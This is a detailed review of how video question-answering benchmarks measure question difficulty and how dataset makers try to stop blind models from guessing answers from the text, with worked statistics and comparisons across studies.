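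The questions in a dataset can vary widely in difficulty even if everyone scores near chance, but those scores won't show the variation. Tapaswi and colleagues' models scored close to chance on MovieQA's clips without subtitles, so their results show little about which questions are harder. Nobody collected people's scores with the clips, and recent language models' scores aren't a reliable measure of difficulty because the models have often memorized details of the films.

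### People are poor judges of what models find hard

A designer may judge correctly how hard a question is for people but not for machines. Eyzaguirre, Vasiljevic and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Complexity in VideoQA via Visual Program Generation*, using NExT-QA, a dataset of everyday videos. They had 30 people sort 150 of its questions by complexity, three at a time. They then combined the results into a single ranking with the Elo system, best known for rating chess players, and compared the ranking with the success of nine models.

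The models did somewhat worse on the questions that people had ranked as most complex, but the relationship was very weak. The models did worst on the questions ranked as average. The participants judged the questions but didn't answer them, so the study shows that people are bad at predicting which questions models get wrong, not that people and models get different questions wrong.

Eyzaguirre and colleagues proposed estimating difficulty from computer code instead. A language model translates each question into a short program that would answer it from the video, and questions with more complicated programs count as harder. They improved on this by learning which pieces of code tend to appear when models fail. They compared methods by how much better a model did on the questions ranked easiest than on those ranked hardest. For LLaVA-Video, which they had not used to develop their method,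 the gap was 17.3 points with their method and 5.2 points when GPT-4 simply rated each question's complexity. The pieces of code associated with failure mostly concerned the order of events and the exact position of objects.

Difficulty levels set by a dataset's designers sometimes match how hard the questions are for people but not for particular models. *PerceptionComp* (2026) has 1,114 five-option questions, each combining several conditions, such as finding an object and then tracking it to a later scene. Experts assigned every question to one of three levels, based on the number of conditions and how hard each one is.

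| Who answered | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 90.18% | 86.00% | 72.25% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 48.21% | 45.51% | 33.49% |
| GPT-o3 | 43.08% | 43.98% | 43.54% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 43.75% | 47.26% | 47.85% |

Participants' accuracy fell with each level, as the experts intended. Gemini-3-Flash, the best model overall, did slightly better on level 3 than on level 1, and GPT-o3 scored about the same on every level. Only 16 of the 23 models did worst on level 3, some of them by less than a point, although the accompanying analysis describes a substantial drop there across models.

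In another recent benchmark, the intended order of difficulty mostly matches the measured one. For *GRAPE-Bench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote three questions of increasing difficulty for each of 572 driving videos recorded in poor conditions, such as rain, fog or darkness. They say the levels "specify intended reasoning demands" and treat accuracy as a separate test of how hard the questions are. All 30 models did worst on the third level, and 28 did best on the first. The exceptions were Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scored 86.7%, 88.8% and 80.8% on the three levels.

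The agreement may be better partly because each of these videos has a question at every level. A dark or confusing video therefore affects all three levels equally, whereas if each level uses different videos, the footage can make the supposedly easy questions harder. The three questions in a group can also differ greatly in difficulty. In one rainy scene, 90% of the models failed the third-level question, which asked them to count the vehicles queuing on the left.

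### What results for each question would show

An average score doesn't show how much questions vary in difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 models take two tests of 1,000 questions and average 70% on both. On the first test, 70 models answer each question correctly, so all the questions are equally hard. On the second, all the models answer the same 700 questions correctly and fail the other 300, so difficulty varies as much as it can. Published scores for MovieQA, TVQA and MarioQA aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

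Results for each question would show whether the questions are about equally hard. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes two statistics that exam designers routinely use. The difficulty index is the average share of the available marks that test-takers get on a question, so a higher index means an easier question. Discrimination is the correlation between the score on a question and the score on the rest of the test. It is high if strong models tend to get the question right and weak ones tend to get it wrong.

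Having only a few answers per question would make difficulty look more varied than it is. If five people answer each question and every question has the same 70% chance of a right answer, all five will be right on about 17% of the questions, and at most two will be right on about 16%. The five answers per question and modality that Madvil, Bitton and Schwartz collected for TVQA are therefore too few to measure how much difficulty varies.

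Difficulty also depends on who takes the test. The same question has a high index among strong models and a low one among weak models. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, separates the two by estimating an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. *Advancing Question Generation with Joint Narrative and Difficulty Control* (2025) sets out its simplest version, the Rasch model, in which the probability of a right answer depends only on the difference between ability θ and difficulty *b*:

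*P* = e^(θ − *b*) / (1 + e^(θ − *b*))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The spread of the difficulty values, *b*, therefore directly measures how much the questions vary in difficulty.

*What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) reports how much question difficulty varies in text benchmarks. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, difficulties estimated from the answers of 5,000 models ranged from −3.40 to 7.29, with a standard deviation of 1.85. A model with a 50% chance of answering the average question correctly would have about an 86% chance on a question one standard deviation easier and a 14% chance on one that is one standard deviation harder. For BBH-structured, a set of reasoning tasks, the standard deviation was 1.19, which gives chances of 77% and 23%.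 By this measure, GSM8K's questions vary more in difficulty. The same calculation for TVQA would show whether its questions vary less in difficulty than those of other datasets, as Heo and colleagues alleged.

The Rasch model needs adjusting for multiple-choice questions because it predicts that a weak enough model will almost never be right, even though such a model could guess correctly. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) uses a fuller statistical model that also estimates a guessing parameter for each question, roughly the chance that a very weak model will get it right. In a dataset with answer bias, that chance differs from question to question. One multiple-choice question about scientific studies had an exceptionally high guessing parameter, possibly because its content is available online and models may have trained on it.

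A question may also look hard because it is faulty. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 23,250 questions from 18 image benchmarks. For 695 of them, no model ever gave the correct answer. Human reviewers found that 27.8% of those 695 were defective, for example because the official answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous. Video benchmarks have the same problem. Piercy and colleagues checked LVBench, a set of questions about long videos, and corrected 20.5% of its official answers.

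A wide spread of difficulty is not enough to make a test useful. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports on a test of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, taken by 12 models. A question separates two models if only one of them answers it correctly, so a question that *k* models answer correctly separates *k*(12 − *k*) of the 66 possible pairs. All 12 models answered 143 questions correctly and none answered another five, so 36.5% of the questions separated no models. A third of the questions accounted for 68.9% of the separations. Yuan and colleagues found a similar concentration of easy questions in the image benchmarks, where the average accuracy of the 12 models was above 90% on almost half the questions.

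Even a perfect estimate of a question's difficulty wouldn't show why the question is easy or hard. A question that models answer from its wording may have the same difficulty index as one they answer from an obvious object on the screen. Piercy and colleagues therefore recommend sorting questions by whether they need only language, a single frame, a short clip or the whole video. This resembles Heo and colleagues' memory-capacity scale, with an added level below the frame for questions that don't need the video.

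## Did writing questions to difficulty levels solve the problem?

DramaQA, a dataset built by researchers who had criticized MovieQA, TVQA and MarioQA, has questions written to four difficulty levels. In practice, the levels separate the questions into only two groups, easier and harder. They did not make the answers harder to guess. On the questions meant to be hardest, a model with the clip scored only about five points higher than a model without it.

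DramaQA has 17,983 five-option questions about 18 episodes (20.5 hours) of the Korean drama *Another Miss Oh*. Choi and colleagues thought the question writers needed to know the characters and the story, so instead of crowdsourcing they hired 20 workers who did, trained them for a day and checked their questions as the work went on. The workers wrote in complete sentences and used characters' names instead of pronouns. The difficulty levels come from two of the three scales Heo and colleagues had proposed, memory capacity and logical complexity.

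| Level | Clip | What the question must require | Usual first word | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shot | One fact, such as a person holding a cup | Who, where, what | 9,313 |
| 2 | Shot | Several facts | Who, where, what | 4,530 |
| 3 | Scene | Several events and their order | How, what | 2,074 |
| 4 | Scene | A cause | Why | 2,066 |

A shot, filmed from a single camera angle, averages 3.6 seconds, and a scene averages 92 seconds.

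About 77% of the questions are at levels 1 and 2. Choi and colleagues consider this natural because every scene contains many shots. But under their working definition, a story must be at least as long as a scene, so only 4,140 questions in their story-understanding dataset are about a story. They had also criticised TVQA+ because most of its questions depend on moments shorter than 15 seconds, yet their own level 1 and 2 questions concern clips that average less than four seconds.

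### Four levels, two groups of scores

Choi and colleagues trained a model that uses the script, the frames and hand-checked labels for the characters in each frame, their actions and their emotions. The model answered 75.96% of the test questions correctly at level 1, 74.65% at level 2, 57.36% at level 3 and 56.63% at level 4. They conclude from this decline that they designed the levels properly.

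The evidence for four separate levels is weak. The model's scores on levels 3 and 4 differ by three questions out of 409, and its scores on levels 1 and 2 by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. Levels 1 and 2 use the same kind of clip and the same question words, so comparing them is a fair test of whether questions that require more facts are harder. They were at most slightly harder for this model, although a memory network like the one from the MovieQA paper scored seven points lower on level 2. One reason for the small difference may be that several facts often appear together. The team's example for level 2, "Where does Tom grab the tissue?", requires knowing that Tom is in the kitchen and that he grabs a tissue, but one frame could show both.

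The only large drop, 17 points, comes between levels 2 and 3, where the clip becomes about 25 times longer, the question words change, and the order of events starts to matter. DramaQA has no level 1 or 2 questions about scenes and no "why" questions about shots, so its results can't show which of these changes makes the questions harder.

The drop may also have causes unrelated to understanding. To save memory, the model took in at most 30 shots, or less than two minutes of footage at the average shot length, so it missed part of any longer scene. It also had 5,799 training questions at level 1 and only 1,244 at level 4. Choi and colleagues, like Heo and colleagues, match the levels to stages of child development, but report no results from people of any age.

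### The same questions without the clip

A table in an appendix to the paper compares the accuracy of a blind BERT baseline with that of the team's model, which had the frames, the script or both.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the longest option | 23.85% | 21.10% | 31.05% | 30.81% | 24.85% |
| Blind BERT | 53.93% | 50.76% | 49.14% | 51.83% | 52.33% |
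| Team's model, script only | 62.03% | 63.58% | 56.15% | 55.58% | 60.95% |
| Team's model, frames only | 74.82% | 70.61% | 54.60% | 56.48% | 69.22% |
| Team's model, both | 75.96% | 74.65% | 57.36% | 56.63% | 71.14% |
| Gain over blind BERT, in points | 22.0 | 23.9 | 8.2 | 4.8 | 18.8 |

BERT's blind accuracy on DramaQA hardly changes from level to level. After correction for guessing, it is equivalent to working out about 40% of the answers from the text, slightly more than RoBERTa's 36% on TVQA. A BERT model trained on about eleven times as many questions scored 46.88% blind on TVQA before correction. The two BERT models differ, but DramaQA seems at least as easy to guess as a dataset its makers had called highly biased.

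The clip raises accuracy a great deal at levels 1 and 2 but very little at levels 3 and 4. Blind accuracy is close to 50% at every level, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the difference. With 409 test questions at level 4, the margin of error on a difference between two scores is up to about seven points, so the 4.8-point gain there could be luck.

The large gains at the lower levels come partly from the labels on the frames. If a label gives a character's name and the word "drink", a question about what that character is doing can be answered almost entirely by reading the label. Given the frames without these labels or the script, the team's model scored 63.28% at level 1 and 56.86% at level 2, only nine and six points above blind BERT. At levels 3 and 4 it was 0.7 and 2.6 points above.

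These comparisons probably make the clip look less useful than it is, because the team's model represents words with GloVe, an older set of word vectors, while the blind baseline uses BERT, which is much better at language. The memory network had the frames and the script but not BERT, and it scored 41.56% at level 3 and 38.63% at level 4, about 8 and 13 points below the blind model. A model with both BERT and the clip might therefore gain more than 4.8 points on the hardest questions. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that BERT could improve their model but left that to others.

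DramaQA also uses a poor comparison to argue that its questions depend on the video. A simple trained model with the clip scored 51.29%, compared with 28.27% for a rule that picks the option most similar to the question, but the rule wasn't trained on DramaQA's questions. Blind BERT, which doesn't see the clip, is a fairer comparison, and it scored a point higher than the simple model with the clip.

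Choi and colleagues accept that the blind score shows "superficial correlations between questions and answers". They guess that the cause is the uneven appearance of characters and objects, which they consider natural in a television drama. This is plausible for "who" questions, because the two lead characters appear far more often than anyone else. It explains little at level 4, where the options are reasons written as full sentences and blind BERT still scored 51.83%. As in MovieQA and TVQA, "why" questions contain many cues that a blind model can use. The correct options also tend to be longer at levels 3 and 4, where always choosing the longest beats chance by 11 points, about a third of blind BERT's margin over chance.

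The small team of workers may be another cause. If all 20 wrote questions, they averaged about 900 each, compared with about 108 for TVQA's writers. Choi and colleagues kept training and test questions from sharing a clip, but they describe no step to keep the same writer's questions out of both. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on TVQA, RoBERTa guessed better when it had trained on questions by the same writer. Hiring a few well-trained people probably gave DramaQA clearer questions than a crowd would have written, but it also gave models more examples of each person's habits.

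### Calculating difficulty instead of assigning it

*StoryVideoQA* replaces difficulty levels with a score that software calculates for each question. The dataset has 363,000 five-option questions about 78 films and three television series. Language models wrote and checked the questions using scripts and subtitles. In a hand-checked sample, about 10% of the questions that passed the automatic checks were faulty.

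The score is the average of three parts. The first concerns the evidence that a question needs. If *l* is the length of the relevant part of the video and *s* is the number of characters, locations and similar elements involved, both measured in standard deviations above the average for that video, then

question difficulty = (1 − σ(*l*))/2 + (1 − σ(*s*))/2

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A question that is average on both counts scores 0.5. One that is a standard deviation below average on both scores 0.73, because the formula treats brief, sparse evidence as harder to find.

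For the second part, the software measures how similar in meaning the right option is to each distractor, and gives a high score if the similarity is either very high or very low. Near-identical options are clearly hard to tell apart. The reason given for scoring very different options as hard is that a model can't rule out distractors that are unlike the right answer. This is doubtful, because Lei and colleagues' model nearly doubled its accuracy on TVQA when random distractors replaced the written ones. The third part is higher when the question and its right answer are less similar in meaning.

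By this measure, perception questions, which ask about something directly visible or audible, are harder than inference questions, which require reasoning about the story. DramaQA's rules imply the opposite order. The formula partly causes this result, because perception questions usually depend on shorter segments with fewer characters and places. But the models were also less accurate on perception questions, and their accuracy doesn't depend on the formula. VideoLLaMA3 scored between 55.5% and 79.0% on the seven kinds of perception question and between 83.6% and 87.0% on the seven kinds of inference question. GPT-5.2, tested on 6,927 hand-checked questions, scored 73.2% to 89.1% on perception and 90.0% to 93.3% on inference. Accuracy also tended to fall as the overall difficulty score rose.

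These results don't prove that inference is easy, because GPT-5.2 may have remembered the films, or the options may have made the right answer look likely. It saw only 32 frames of each video, about one every four minutes of an average film, which is very little for following a plot. To test for memory, the team replaced the names of characters and places with placeholders such as "Character 1". VideoLLaMA2's accuracy fell from 70.13% to 58.61%, so it had relied partly on the names, but it still did better on inference questions than on perception questions. The models still had the video, so this test doesn't measure how many questions they could have answered from the options alone.

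The two rankings conflict because DramaQA counts the steps in the reasoning, while the formula mostly measures how hard it is to find the evidence. A question about a character's motives takes more reasoning than one about the colour of a coat, but the film may return to the motives many times and show the coat once.

### Do the levels match what people find hard?

Recent video benchmarks that sort questions by difficulty mostly use three levels, from recognition to reasoning. *VGenST-Bench* (2026) has about 33,000 questions about generated videos. Its levels are recognising objects, understanding a scene over time, and reasoning about the scene, including predicting what comes next. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) has 3,200 questions, and its levels are gathering visual information, following changes over time, and complex reasoning.

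*Video-MME-v2* also addresses some of DramaQA's problems with guessing. Its team kept the eight options similar in average length and used current models to look for questions with shortcuts in the wording. Guessing still helped, as Gemini 3.6 Flash scored about twice the chance level when Piercy and colleagues tested it blind. Human experts scored 90.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 49.4 on a scale that rewards getting groups of related questions right. People can therefore answer the questions, but a single overall score can't show whether they find the reasoning questions hardest.

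A small test can check whether difficulty labels match how hard people find the questions. For *PARSE* (2026), a set of 10,800 Persian text questions labelled easy, medium or hard, three annotators answered a sample of 270 without knowing the labels. For every type of question, they did best on the easy ones and worst on the hard ones. Choi and colleagues could have run a test of this size on DramaQA with a few viewers who had never seen the series.

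People's results also depend on how they watch. In *PerceptionComp*, ordinary participants did worse at each higher level. Experts who could rewatch the videos without limit got every question right at all three levels. Participants who could watch only once scored 20.3%, 19.1% and 17.6%, about what random guessing would give. So the levels separated the questions only for the ordinary participants, who could rewatch but had limited patience. The single-viewing scores are surprisingly low, because anyone who remembered part of the video should have been able to rule out some options.

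Labels based on the number of reasoning steps are also an unreliable measure of difficulty for models outside video. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* tested 12 models on financial regulation questions, with 160 labelled easy, 182 medium and 64 hard. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three models, most sharply for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 83.1% to 68.8%. The paper treats the inconsistent pattern across models as a fault in the labels. Asking a model to assign the labels may not help. *ViRectify* (2025) prompts a model to rate video questions from 1, for simple observation, to 5, for outside knowledge and creative problem-solving. In Eyzaguirre and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's complexity ratings only weakly predicted which questions models got wrong.

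Measured difficulty often depends more on a question's subject than on how much reasoning it requires. *TAKE 85* (2026), a test about how films are made, compares 100 questions that three large models all answered well with 100 that they all failed. Of these, the models failed all 33 questions about sound design and all 20 about technique, but did well on more than 80% of those about colour, music, lighting and themes. Sound design and music both reach the viewer through the soundtrack, so the type of input doesn't explain the difference between them.

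Measured difficulty also changes as models improve. *Perception Test 2026* (2026), a report on a yearly competition, gives the winning system's accuracy on each of 141 questions. The 2026 winner scored above 95% on 66 of them, compared with 36 for the 2025 winner. It still scored 50% or lower on two questions, both about physics, down from 14 a year earlier.

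## Can guessable questions be removed or made harmless?

Dataset makers can throw out the questions that a blind model gets right, repair them, or change the scoring so that guessing gains no points. Throwing them out takes the least work and was the first remedy proposed for MovieQA. It lowers blind scores, but it also removes some good questions and keeps some bad ones.

### Throwing out what a blind model gets right

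Jasani and colleagues dropped every MovieQA question that their word-vector program answered correctly before it had trained on any of the questions. This removed about 40% of the dataset. They then trained and tested two blind models on the dropped questions and on the rest.

| Blind model | All questions | Dropped questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jasani and colleagues' program | 49.88% | 99.41% | 25.68% |
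| The model supplied with TVQA | 32.50% | 47.80% | 22.50% |

The 99.41% means little, since the program could already answer those questions by definition. The 25.68% is more informative because the program would have scored 0% on the remaining questions without training, so training brought it back above the 20% expected by chance. The second model also did worse on the remaining questions, so the filter wasn't specific to one program. But both models were weak at language by later standards. The filter looks for options that share plot vocabulary with the question, whereas RoBERTa's blind score of 37.33% on MovieQA came from clues in the wording, so RoBERTa could probably still guess many of the questions that the filter kept.

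The filter also drops sound questions that the program happened to guess correctly. If the program worked out 25% of the answers and guessed at random on the rest, it would get 40% right, and more than a third of the dropped questions would be ones it had guessed by luck. Other dropped questions are guessable only for a program that has learned from the plot. One asks where a plane makes an emergency landing on the way to Las Vegas, and the options are Raleigh, Casper, Reno, Atlanta and Kansas City. Someone who hasn't seen the film or read its plot has no way to choose, so the question is a reasonable test of whether a viewer was paying attention.

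Some of the questions that survive filtering are odd. Jasani and colleagues give the example "How does the Joker die?", but the plot sentence they list as its source is about the Bat-Signal, not the Joker's death. Another question asks how a lawyer secures a not guilty verdict, and one option is that he doesn't. A question with the wrong official answer is especially likely to survive, because a model that guesses sensibly will not choose that answer. Suppose 5% of a dataset's official answers are wrong. If a filter removes 40% of the questions but none of these, their share rises to about 8%, and if it removes 76%, their share rises to about 21%.

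*Video-Index* applied a stricter version of this filtering to 381,614 multiple-choice questions from 112 benchmarks and removed 76% of them. It first removed the questions that Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, could answer from the text, from the options alone or from a single frame. It then removed those that a smaller model could answer from 32 frames, in order or shuffled. This last step also drops questions that the smaller model answers by using the video properly, so it removes easy questions as well as those with shortcuts.

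The final benchmark consists of 840 of the hardest remaining questions. Claude Opus 5 checked the answers against the frames because some answer keys might have been wrong. The results of filtering depend on the model used to do it. Qwen3-VL-8B, which did the filtering, scored 1.4% without the video, while Claude Opus 5 scored 21.3% on the same questions without the video and 56.8% with it.

Human volunteers scored 55.0% with the video, while GPT-6 Astra, which could use tools to search the footage, scored 79.3%. Either the questions are hard for people too, or some of the answers are still doubtful. Using a model to check the answers may also favour questions where models agree with the answer key.

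### Weighing the text against the video

A blind model can be right about a question that the video would still help it answer. Korkut and colleagues therefore gave each question in the traffic-accident benchmarks a shortcut score, which sets the evidence in the text against the help from the video:

*S* = *T* − *V*

*T* measures how easily a question can be answered from text alone. Three language models answer without the video, and *T* is their average score. A wrong answer scores 0, and a right answer scores up to 1, with a higher score the more certain the model was. *V* measures how much the video raises the probability that a model gives to the right option, averaged over two video models and divided by 1 − 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of options. The filter keeps a question if *S* is at most 0.1.

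In an invented example, two of the three language models answer a five-option question correctly, with certainties of 0.6 and 0.3, so *T* is 0.3. The video raises the probability of the right answer by 0.2 on average, so *V* is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. *S* is then 0.05, and the question is kept. If the video had raised the probability by only 0.1, *S* would be about 0.18 and the question would be removed. A simple filter would remove the question in both cases if its blind model had answered correctly.

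Korkut and colleagues compared the shortcut score with two simpler filters. LLM-Inspector drops a question if at least two of four language models answer it correctly, and B-Clean drops it if either of two video models answers it correctly without the video. They then tested LLaVA-OneVision, which none of the filters had used, on the filtered questions. The table gives its accuracy with the video and its blind accuracy, which is calculated from the blind gaps they report.

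| Benchmark and filter | Questions left | Blind | With video | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU, no filter | 2,453 | 45.7% | 45.5% | −0.2 points |
| MM-AU, LLM-Inspector | 1,252 | 31.5% | 31.8% | 0.3 points |
| MM-AU, B-Clean | 701 | 15.0% | 23.5% | 8.6 points |
| MM-AU, shortcut score | 836 | 30.4% | 37.8% | 7.4 points |
| VRU-Accident, no filter | 6,000 | 50.1% | 63.0% | 12.9 points |
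| VRU-Accident, LLM-Inspector | 3,926 | 37.2% | 52.8% | 15.6 points |
| VRU-Accident, B-Clean | 2,709 | 21.8% | 52.4% | 30.6 points |
| VRU-Accident, shortcut score | 4,088 | 43.8% | 69.3% | 25.5 points |

The two visual gains for B-Clean differ from the published ones. Korkut and colleagues report −19.91 points on MM-AU and −10.65 on VRU-Accident, and conclude that the simple rule throws out visually useful questions. But their definition of visual gain, applied to the accuracies in the same table, gives different figures. The −10.65 equals the model's accuracy with video after filtering minus its accuracy with video before filtering, which suggests a calculation error. Applying the definition consistently gives B-Clean the largest visual gain on both benchmarks.

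The shortcut score keeps more questions than B-Clean, but they are easier to guess. On VRU-Accident, it keeps 68% of the questions and leaves blind accuracy almost 19 points above chance, while B-Clean keeps 45% and lowers blind accuracy to slightly below chance. On MM-AU, B-Clean lowers blind accuracy to five points below chance, so the wording of the remaining questions tends to point to a wrong option, a pattern that a program could also learn to exploit.

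The shortcut score is itself biased. If the footage leads the two small video models to rate the right answer as less likely, *V* is negative and *S* goes up. The filter can then drop a question that a better model would answer from the footage. Korkut and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the models used to compute it and that their threshold may not suit other datasets.

Training also reversed part of the filter's effect. After Korkut and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on accident data, its blind gap on the filtered MM-AU questions rose from 19.4 to 24.0 points, and its visual gain fell from 6.5 to 3.4. Some clues left after filtering help a model only once it has seen similar questions.

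### Training a blind model on the test set

Brown and colleagues designed their method to catch such clues. They split a benchmark's test questions into five parts, train a blind language model on four and score it on the fifth, then repeat this until each part has been held out once. They compare the result with the same model's score before this training. The difference measures how much the model learned from patterns in the test set rather than from its earlier training. The procedure takes about 36 minutes for 5,130 questions on one graphics processor.

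| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (images, academic subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Most of these scores are the average probability the model gives to the right option, so they aren't comparable with ordinary accuracy. VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use templates, as MarioQA does, and their answers follow patterns that a model can learn. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of 64 cases.

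MMMU has few such patterns, yet GPT-4o answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image, which suggests it is using knowledge from its original training. Video-MME is closer to MMMU, since GPT-4o scores 46.6% without the video and the test set has few patterns to learn. A filter that looks for such patterns will therefore do little to reduce guessing on Video-MME.

Brown and colleagues also tried to repair VSI-Bench. They removed 54% of the benchmark using handwritten rules for each type of question, based on answer statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category. They then tested a video model trained on 10,000 questions made with the same templates. Its score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the difference grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing 54% of the questions at random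 left the difference at 12.4 on average, a useful check that Jasani and colleagues and Korkut and colleagues did not report. An automatic version, which repeatedly removes the most guessable questions and retests the rest, widened the difference to between 14.1 and 14.7 points when it removed the same share of questions.

Pruning also changed the mix of difficulty, removing 85.7% of the medium-level questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. A dataset maker would have to write new questions to restore a good spread. Brown and colleagues therefore released the smaller set as a separate benchmark. They did not run their diagnosis again on the remaining questions, and they warn that pruning can create new patterns. Their two diagnostic methods, a language model and a simpler statistical one, also picked largely different questions for removal.

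### Keeping writers apart

Filtering out guessable questions shrinks a dataset, but dividing the questions differently between training and test sets doesn't have to. Yang and colleagues recommended that no annotator's questions appear in both sets. However, RoBERTa's average blind accuracy on TVQA stayed far above chance even on questions by annotators whose work it hadn't trained on.

Splitting TVQA by question writer would have taken little extra work. Each worker wrote seven questions about a clip, and the dataset has almost exactly seven questions per clip, so one person apparently wrote all the questions for any given clip. A split by writer would therefore also have kept each clip within a single split, though it requires a record of who wrote each question.

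When few writers contribute to the test set, the result depends heavily on who they are, because some writers' answers are much easier to guess than others'. Yang and colleagues suggest using such results to find poor annotators during data collection, and dropping the most predictable writer might have helped more than any new split.

Splitting a dataset by question writer affects only models that train on it. Most current models are tested on video benchmarks without such training, so they can't have learned an individual writer's habits from the dataset, but they can still use habits that writers share.

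### Testing questions as people or models write them

Yang and colleagues proposed a blind model to check questions as annotators write them, but did not build it. *CinePile* (2024) applied a related idea to about 305,000 film-clip questions that language models had written from audio descriptions and dialogue.

1. Three language models answered each question from the question and options alone. If several were right, the team treated the question as weak.
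2. Another model, LLaMA 3.1 70B, answered the weak questions, also without the clip. When it was right, it explained how it had found the answer.
3. The model that writes the questions used this explanation to change the question or the options.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeated until LLaMA failed, up to five times.

This repaired about 90% of the weak questions. The team removed the roughly 80 unrepaired questions from the test set but kept about 4,500 in the training set, where a model can still learn from them how to guess.

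*CinePile* describes guessable questions as a small fraction of the dataset. But if the 4,500 questions that resisted repair are 9% of the weak ones, the training set must have had about 50,000 weak questions, or roughly one in six. The repair rate was also measured against only one model, LLaMA. LLaMA's failure to guess an answer is weak evidence that a newer model would also fail, as the blind scores on *Video-Index* show.

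*CineMME* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead tests draft questions on models that can see the video. The dataset has 1,600 multiple-choice and 316 open-ended questions about short narrative videos. If a small video model answers a draft multiple-choice question correctly, a stronger model reads its reasoning and writes more tempting distractors. This makes the questions harder, but it doesn't show whether the small model used a shortcut or understood the clip.

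People then checked every question, including whether it needed the video. Liu and colleagues estimate that this work on the questions took 600 hours, or about 19 minutes for each question they kept. TVQA's workers would have spent about a minute and a half per question if they earned the US minimum wage.

Another method is to write wrong options that attract models that take shortcuts. *Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (2026) describes 320 questions about videos that average 15 minutes. Each question has a wrong option that looks plausible given only part of the input, such as the question alone or one short, striking clip. A model that picks that option has probably taken the shortcut, so its errors are more informative than usual. But if the tempting option is always wrong, a model trained on such questions could learn to avoid it.

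Overall, these methods have not yet made new benchmarks harder to guess. *Video-Index* found that attacks using no frames nearly matched or beat the full-video score on 19% of the benchmarks released up to 2024 and 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. Its team suspects that language models, which now write or polish many questions, leave recurring patterns in the text.

### One question, two clips

A dataset maker can leave clues in the text but design the test so that they are useless. *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) does this with about 55,000 questions about physical events, using footage from nine sources that include robot recordings and first-person video. Each question comes with two very similar clips that have opposite answers, and a model gets credit only if it is right about both.

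A random guesser has a 1/2 chance on each clip, so it gets both right 25% of the time. A model that uses only the text gets the same question for both clips, but the correct answers differ. If it picks the first option with probability *p*, it gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. This falls to 16% when *p* = 0.8, and to 0% when the model always gives the same answer. So a preference for one answer, whether it comes from the wording, common sense or the order of the options, can only lower the score.

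People answered 92.9% of the pairs correctly, and the best open model answered 40.2%. After correction for guessing, the model's score corresponds to knowing the answer to about 20% of the pairs. Scoring each question separately would have given the model a higher score, about 70% (40.2 + 59.8 / 2) if it answered correctly for one clip in every pair it failed. Random guessing earns 50% under that scoring.

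Krojer and colleagues keep the text the same and change the video. For old films, Zaranis and colleagues instead paired a true statement with a false one about the same film, so a model could still benefit if the true statement sounded likelier or if it had memorized the film. Chance is 25% in both cases.

Pairing clips doesn't force a model to follow events over time, since a single frame may be enough to tell two clips apart. *TimeBlind* (2026) deals with this by pairing videos that have the same static content and differ only in timing or order. It has 600 pairs and 2,400 video-question combinations. The best of more than 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, correctly told apart 48.2% of the pairs, compared with 98.2% for people.

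The hardest part is finding the second clip. According to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, a page that tracks scores on Krojer and colleagues' benchmark, software paired the videos automatically. This is possible with large collections of videos of people or robots handling objects, because many of the recordings are nearly alike. A television episode contains only one version of each scene. No clip shows Robin holding a martini glass instead of a beer bottle while she talks to Ted about Zoey, and it is hard to imagine a nearly identical clip that gives a different reason why someone left the room. The method suits questions about actions and physics much better than questions about stories.

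### Balancing the answers

Balancing means making the possible answers to a type of question about equally common. This is easiest when software generates the questions from templates, because it can produce more than the dataset needs and discard the surplus. Suppose a template yields 1,000 counting questions, and the answer is two for 550 of them, one for 250, three for 150 and four for 50. Always answering "two" scores 55%. If the software keeps 50 questions for each answer, that strategy scores 25%, but only 200 questions are left. The balanced set also no longer reflects how often each number occurs in real footage.

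Results on the traffic benchmarks suggest that balancing the answers helps but isn't enough. Korkut and colleagues note that SUTD-TrafficQA samples its answer options to reduce repetition. Blind video models scored about 6 points above chance on it, compared with 33 points on MM-AU, where one answer recurs often. VRU-Accident also has varied answers, including 437 different reasons for accidents, yet blind models scored 22 points above chance. GPT-4o wrote its distractors, and a model may be able to tell them from the right answers by some feature other than how often they appear. These datasets differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

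### Dropping the options

Most of RoBERTa's blind advantage on MovieQA and TVQA came from the answer options, so the simplest remedy is to remove them. Answers are then harder to mark. For MovieRecapsQA, Shaar and colleagues have a language model split each answer into individual claims. A second step checks the claims against the dialogue and a list of facts drawn from the recap video. A third judges whether each claim is relevant to answering the question, whether or not it is true.

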